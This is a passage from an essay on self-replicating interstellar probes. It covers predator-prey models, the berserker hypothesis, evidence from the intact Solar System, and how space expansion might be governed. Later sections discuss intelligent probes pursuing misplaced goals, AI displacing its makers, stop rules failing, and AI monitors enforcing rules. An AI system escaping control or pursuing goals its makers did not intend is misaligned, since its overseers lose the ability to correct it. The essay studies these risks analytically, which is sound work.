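The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Prey copy themselves at a rate b_R and have no natural limit. Predators kill prey in encounters that become more frequent as either population grows, so prey losses are proportional to R × P. The constant d_R measures how deadly these encounters are. Predators turn the same encounters into new predators at a rate b_P, and die or break down at a rate d_P.

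When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until they are killing prey faster than the prey can reproduce. The prey become scarce, the predators starve, the prey recover and the cycle begins again. The populations circle around a balance point, which comes from setting both rates of change to zero:

R = d_P / b_P and P = b_R / d_R

The number of prey at this point depends only on the predators' own rates. If the prey copied themselves twice as fast, there would be twice as many predators but the same number of prey.

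In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) applied these equations to a network of 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy. Each star had its own predator and prey populations, and probes moved along links between neighbouring stars, with less traffic over longer distances. Forgan also limited the prey at each star to a carrying capacity K by multiplying their growth term by (1 − R/K). Every run began with probes at only one star.

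When every star had identical conditions and a carrying capacity of 20,000 prey, the populations oscillated with a period of about nine million years before settling down. When Forgan made travel between stars a million times rarer, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle but ended with similar totals. Varying the prey's growth rate from star to star kept the oscillations going, and varying the carrying capacity made them irregular. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, and Forgan concluded that predation is "weak at best" as a solution to the Fermi paradox.

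Forgan's chosen values put the balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star, ignoring migration. Predation therefore keeps the prey about 95% below the number each star could support, but over a thousand machines remain in every system. This result is limited because Forgan's runs varied the prey's growth, the carrying capacity and the migration rate, but not the predators' own rates, which determine how many prey survive. If each encounter produced a thousand times as many new predators, the balance would fall to one prey probe per star, and chance losses could then wipe out the prey in many systems. The equations cannot show these extinctions because they allow fractions of a probe to survive and recover.

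### Mutants that can also mine

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, questioned a more basic assumption. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They therefore gave the predators a second source of growth, at a rate A, and let prey mutate into predators at a small rate B. In the notation used above, their model is

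dR/dt = b_R R − d_R R P − B R

dP/dt = b_P R P − d_P P + A P + B R

They assumed that mining alone lets predators multiply faster than they break down, so A is larger than d_P. This removes the cycle, because predators no longer starve when prey become scarce. Their number keeps rising until they destroy prey faster than the prey can copy themselves. The prey die out, and the predators continue to grow exponentially, about as fast as the original probes would have without mutation. The same happens if mutation occurs only once, at the start. The model treats all the probes as one well-mixed population, so it leaves out Wiley's point about distance and is more convincing for a single planetary system than for a galaxy.

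Chen and colleagues advise designers against an obvious safeguard, a code that shuts down a probe's search for materials once it has mutated too far to recognise the originals as its own kind. Linking the search to recognition makes it more likely that one mutation will affect both, which could produce a predator that has lost the ability to mine and can eat only the original probes. The populations would then oscillate or settle at a fixed level, as in the simpler equations, and the probes would stop spreading exponentially. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the two functions independent, so that any mutants can keep growing.

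This advice is for makers who want their probes to spread whatever happens. Makers who fear a runaway should want the opposite, since a predator that cannot mine would at least limit the number of probes. The warning about linked functions is still useful to them, because a stop rule that shares components with the system it is meant to stop can fail along with it.

Both models were attempts to explain why we see no probes, so neither includes the damage that probes would do. Forgan assumed that a star's raw materials never run out, and Chen and colleagues set no limit on growth in their main model. But in both models some machines survive and keep consuming material, either as a mixed population or as mutants alone. Makers therefore could not rely on predation as a safeguard, and it could undermine a replication cap they had built in. Original probes that had reached the cap could not replace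 their losses, so predators would remove the safe machines and leave the uncapped ones. A predator that no longer distinguishes its own kind from ore might also treat a civilisation's spacecraft and settlements as ore.

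## Probes that destroy on purpose and the risks of space expansion

A berserker is a self-replicating probe whose purpose is to seek out and destroy life or civilisations, whereas a predatory mutant would destroy a civilisation only as a by-product of looking for metal. The name comes from Fred Saberhagen's series of stories, which began with "Fortress Ship" in January 1963. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers*, the machines are usually enormous spaceships, run by artificial intelligence and able to wipe out life on entire worlds. Theodore Sturgeon had imagined a similar doomsday machine, left over from an ancient interstellar war, in 1948.

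### The berserker hypothesis

In "The Great Silence" (1983), David Brin considered whether such machines could explain the Fermi paradox. If anyone released them even once, they would spread through the Galaxy and destroy each new civilisation soon after it discovered radio, leaving nobody to send signals or settle the Earth. Of the many explanations Brin reviewed, he found only two that fitted the observations without requiring all civilisations to behave alike. These were "Deadly Probes" and "Ecological Holocaust", in which expanding civilisations exhaust the regions they settle.

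*Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of proposed solutions, suggests that destructive probes could come from malevolent makers or from a mutation in a peaceful probe. Malevolent makers would have to be among the Galaxy's first technological civilisations. The probes might home in on radio signals or sweep the Galaxy systematically. Either way, the hypothesis predicts that searches for extraterrestrial signals will find almost none, except perhaps from pockets that malfunctioning probes have missed.

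Ellery finds a motive for building berserkers in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Players who meet repeatedly can punish an attack, so cooperation may be the better choice. Ellery argues that civilisations ignorant of each other's behaviour play only once, which favours destroying the other side. But attacking is better only if it is likely to succeed and does the attacker little harm. Here the attacker would release a weapon that copies itself and might mutate, and a failed attack would give the survivor a strong reason to strike back.

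### Have berserkers had time to find us?

Life has existed on Earth for well over three billion years, and for more than two billion it has kept oxygen in the atmosphere, which a distant telescope could detect. Brin points out in *Xenology* that only simple microbes lived here for two billion years, so visitors who were careless with their garbage could have changed the whole history of life. Berserkers that attacked every living planet would have had plenty of time to reach this one. Life's survival therefore seems to be strong evidence against such berserkers, though not against those that wait for technology to appear before attacking.

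Human radio emissions have so far provided only a weak test for this second kind of probe. A probe d light years away would detect our emissions after d years and, at 12% of light speed, take another d/0.12 years to get here. The total is about 9.3d years, so in a century only a probe within 11 light years could have detected us and arrived. That volume contains about a dozen star systems. Even this distance is an overestimate, since the earliest broadcasts were weak.

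Wiley estimates that a civilisation could build self-replicating probes within 200 to 500 years of becoming technological. To reach it before then, berserkers moving at 12% of light speed would have to wait within about 20 to 50 light years of every potential target. Our survival through a century of radio use is evidence against a berserker at every star, but not against a network with stations a few dozen light years apart. Faster probes could wait further away.

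*Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster by Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), analysed the scenario with game theory. It concluded that even slowly replicating berserkers capable of destroying other civilisations would very likely have reached humanity already. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a Galaxy policed by berserkers would be stable, because the machines might sometimes switch to rapid growth.

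I find Hanson's objection especially damaging to the berserker hypothesis. To fit what astronomers see, berserkers must be ruthless towards civilisations yet leave nearly all the Galaxy's rock and metal alone for perhaps billions of years. Their cap on replication must last all that time, even as they repair or replace themselves, because a berserker that lost its cap would multiply until its effects were hard to miss. The hypothesis therefore requires extraordinarily reliable machines, though it does not require all civilisations to behave alike.

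### What an intact Solar System shows

Freitas (1985) calculated in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* that 99.999% of the space around the Sun and 99.96% of the surface area of its planets, moons and asteroids had not been searched for objects one to ten metres across. Spacecraft have since mapped the Moon in detail, but most of the rest remains unsearched.

Probes might even have mined the Solar System without our noticing. Freitas (1983) estimated in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* that 100 billion probes, enough to explore the Galaxy, would weigh about as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. If each planetary system supplied the material for only ten probes, the Solar System would have lost about 100 million tonnes, the mass of an asteroid 400 metres wide.

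But this counts only the finished, fuelled probes. Building ten probes would require 600 billion tonnes of ore by the figures for Freitas's own REPRO design, roughly the mass of an asteroid seven kilometres wide. The pit left by mining that much ore on a moon of Saturn could still pass for an ordinary feature of the landscape, especially after millions of years of impacts.

A runaway population would have left much more obvious traces. Freitas thought that an exploitative civilisation nearby would have turned the planets into machines and stripped the Sun of its fuel, and then "we would not be here to discuss the outcome". He took our existence as proof that no such civilisation had been active nearby. The timing seems to strengthen this conclusion. Probes could cross the Galaxy in a few million to a few hundred million years, so most runaways from the Galaxy's first several billion years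 should have arrived by now.

Astronomers would find their own planetary system intact whether runaway probes had consumed 1% of all systems in the universe or 99%, because consumed systems contain no astronomers. We therefore cannot tell from our intact Solar System alone which kind of universe we live in. Some philosophers would argue that our existence is evidence for the safer universe, because it contains more observers, but others reject that inference. The same problem weakens the evidence from life's long survival on Earth.

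The selection effect hides only disasters that leave nobody to observe them. Probes that consumed the asteroids and small moons but spared the Earth would have left us alive to see the damage. The asteroids look untouched, which is evidence against a runaway of this kind.

Astronomers can also look for runaways elsewhere. Machines that surrounded a star to collect its light, forming a Dyson sphere, would emit waste heat as infrared radiation. Ellery reports that searches with two infrared space telescopes found no such spheres, and that nobody has seen a galaxy full of them. These searches could miss a population that used rock and fusion fuel, as REPRO does, because its stars would shine normally.

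*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now. Runaway probes could therefore have started in far more places than in our galaxy alone, but we would still not be here if any had consumed the Solar System.

Humanity's late arrival is also evidence against very frequent waves, if planets where intelligence evolves sooner than it did here are common. If waves reached the average planetary system once every billion years, only about 1% of systems would remain untouched for 4.5 billion years, so most surviving observers would live on those faster planets. Our lateness is little evidence against waves that reach each system only once in 50 billion years.

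### Would an intelligent probe stay harmless?

Wiley thinks fears of a runaway reflect "biological bias", the belief that computers cannot match the human mind. He describes three ways probes could become a cancer. A malevolent civilisation might release them deliberately. A civilisation slightly more advanced than ours might recklessly add self-replication to an otherwise ordinary probe. Or a civilisation at least a thousand years ahead of us might build a brilliant machine for peaceful exploration that then goes wrong.

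He sets deliberate release aside because neither Tipler nor Sagan and Newman had it in mind. He thinks they disagreed because Sagan and Newman were picturing the reckless design, while Tipler was picturing the brilliant one. He expects a brilliant probe to examine its own workings as well as its offspring. He argues that if we cannot imagine "a group of brilliant and wise humans" turning into such a cancer as they explored the Galaxy, we should not expect intelligent probes to do so.

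The test is circular because it describes the explorers as wise. A machine can be very good at achieving a goal its makers did not intend. Ellery, who wants a probe's AI to be constrained as well as capable, warns that a superintelligence acting in the physical world could compete with humanity for resources.

Checking offspring also would not help if the makers gave the first probe a subtly wrong goal, because every faithful copy would have the same goal and none would look abnormal to the others.

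*Survival Strategies* (2008) raises a further difficulty for intelligent systems that can modify themselves, which need to predict whether a change will eventually lead them to destroy themselves. The paper connects this to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this for every program. The same limit applies to predicting whether a modified probe will ever break its rules. Engineers can partly avoid the problem by allowing only changes they know how to check, but this would restrict the flexible intelligence that Wiley relies on.

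*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that a civilisation must survive long enough for AI to run its industry in space, and may then expand in ways that are hard to observe. The proposal does not depend on unconstrained replication. It is also more hopeful, because civilisations that reach this stage may be better than average at controlling their machines. However, an AI that had displaced its makers could also reach this stage, so reaching it does not guarantee that the makers' aims survived.

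### More settlements, more chances of disaster

People often recommend settling space as protection against extinction. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that existential threats to a species shrink as it spreads, because even one self-sufficient colony could repopulate the Earth after a disaster. This argument is persuasive for asteroid impacts and wars confined to one planet, but much less so for a danger that can follow the colonists.

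In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, PhD student JordanStone (2025) argues that this kind of danger could make expansion self-defeating. The essay covers events that could destroy the potential of a civilisation of any size, including self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligence and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. JordanStone is certain that self-replicating machines are possible and estimates a 75% chance that they would end a galactic civilisation if someone released them.

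The essay takes its example from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who imagined "griefers" launching one replicating probe that would build powerful lasers and attack every planet with signs of technology. The griefers would probably die too. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive would be a desire to end suffering on an enormous scale, but says the motive hardly matters given so many potential culprits and so much time.

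As with restraint among alien civilisations, having more independent star systems raises the chance that at least one will release a deliberately destructive probe. If each of 1,000 independent systems has a 0.1% chance of doing so over some period, the chance of at least one release is about 63%. With 10,000 systems it is 99.995%. To keep the total risk at 1% with 1,000 systems, each would have to reduce its own chance to about one in 100,000.

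In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord combined this risk with the protection that colonies provide. He supposed that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone, and that survivors can resettle any dead planet. For n planets, the risk of losing everything in a century is roughly

0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000

as long as n is well below a million. The risk falls from 10% with one planet to about 1% with two, and reaches its lowest point, around seven in a million, with six. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection. With a million planets, the risk is about 63% per century. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but his model shows how settling a few worlds could make humanity safer while settling millions made it less safe.

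These calculations assume that star systems fail independently. If all 1,000 systems in the earlier example had the same safeguards and could only fail together, the chance of a release would be 0.1% instead of 63%. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between. One commenter, OscarD, suggested making systems more alike for this reason, but worried that doing so would reduce freedom and diversity.

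Another commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that we may be uncertain about a fact that all the systems have in common. If there is a 50% chance that good defences always stop self-replicating machines, the risk of disaster in the 1,000-system example falls to 32%, and no number of extra systems can raise it above 50%. JordanStone replied that a civilisation would struggle to tell perfect safety from a tiny remaining risk, and that over enough time the tiny risk would still be fatal.

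That reply holds only if the risk stops falling. If the risk starts at 1% per century and drops by a tenth of its value every century, the total over all future time is about 10%. Ord likewise argued that lasting survival requires risk to keep shrinking. He also warned that the risk of accidents could grow with the number of settlements, even if they all cooperated.

### Could defenders contain a release?

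Tipler thought a wave of replication would be unstoppable, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The commenters on JordanStone's essay disagreed more about whether such a wave could be stopped than about the arithmetic. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Stross's griefers attack civilisations that are not yet powerful. An advanced civilisation could watch for replicating machines and destroy them before they had built dangerous weapons. JordanStone could not imagine a defence against a probe that studies its opponent and redesigns itself in response, but admitted that this was a minority view.

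Finnveden also reported an argument that distance favours defenders. An attacker ten light years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive. In those 20 years, a habitat accelerating at a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity could move about 200 million kilometres, further than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the habitat changed course unpredictably, the attacker would not know where to aim. But planets cannot dodge this way, and the argument does not apply to a probe already in the system.

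Growth rate matters at least as much as weapons. If a runaway starts at an undefended star six light years from the nearest defenders, they would see the first signs after six years, and a REPRO-like craft would need another 51 years to get there. By then, a runaway with REPRO's 52-year doubling time would have doubled only once, while one that doubled every year would have had time for 57 doublings and would have run out of material long before. Containing fast replicators would therefore require defenders in every system before the release.

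### Who could enforce a ban?

JordanStone proposes banning interstellar travel until humanity has a system for governing the settlements. The system would have to spread with or ahead of the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would need to know every route to a galactic disaster, observe any activity that might lead to one and have the power to stop it. It would also have to bring in newly emerging alien civilisations. JordanStone says the requirements for knowledge and power "basically describe God", and suggests that humanity might need a superintelligence before it expands.

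Other proposals in the discussion are less demanding. The commenter Buck expected AI monitors to travel with settlers and enforce the law on the spot, without waiting years for instructions. Ord suggested that settlements share a common constitution or lack the means to cause a galactic disaster. JordanStone also considered staying near the Sun and sending machines to bring back resources, though those machines would need strict limits on copying too.

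Monitors would have to remain trustworthy for as long as the settlements lasted, and correcting a rebellious star system from outside might be very hard. Another commenter, Aviel Parrack, noted that if star systems are easy to defend, outsiders could not stop atrocities inside them. The same advantage could protect a system preparing to release runaway probes. If attack is easier, outsiders could enforce the rules more effectively, but anyone who wanted to destroy their neighbours could also do so more easily.

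*There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) raises the possibility that a galactic network of probes already guards against "any runaway virus-like infestation", perhaps by enforcing the rule "you move—you die". *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers a gentler possibility, in which a single civilisation controls our region and its probes are watching us. Control by one civilisation would remove the need for many to agree. But a network that reached every star, killed offenders and replaced its lost probes would be hard to distinguish from berserkers, and its makers would face the same problems of mutation and misplaced goals.

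Governments have more control before launch. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) explains that the Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space but requires them to oversee private missions and lets them keep ownership of what they send. These rules could extend a state's jurisdiction to an interstellar craft, although distance would still limit the state's control. An episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast raises the possibility of setting some rules for all our descendants before they spread too far apart to coordinate.

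JordanStone thinks that faster ships could catch an early mission and invite its crew to join a later system of government. Catching a single craft looks feasible. A ship that left 1,000 years later at half the speed of light would overtake one travelling at 12% of light speed after another 316 years, about 158 light years from home. If the first craft were a self-replicating probe, however, the pursuers would also have to find every copy it had made along the way.
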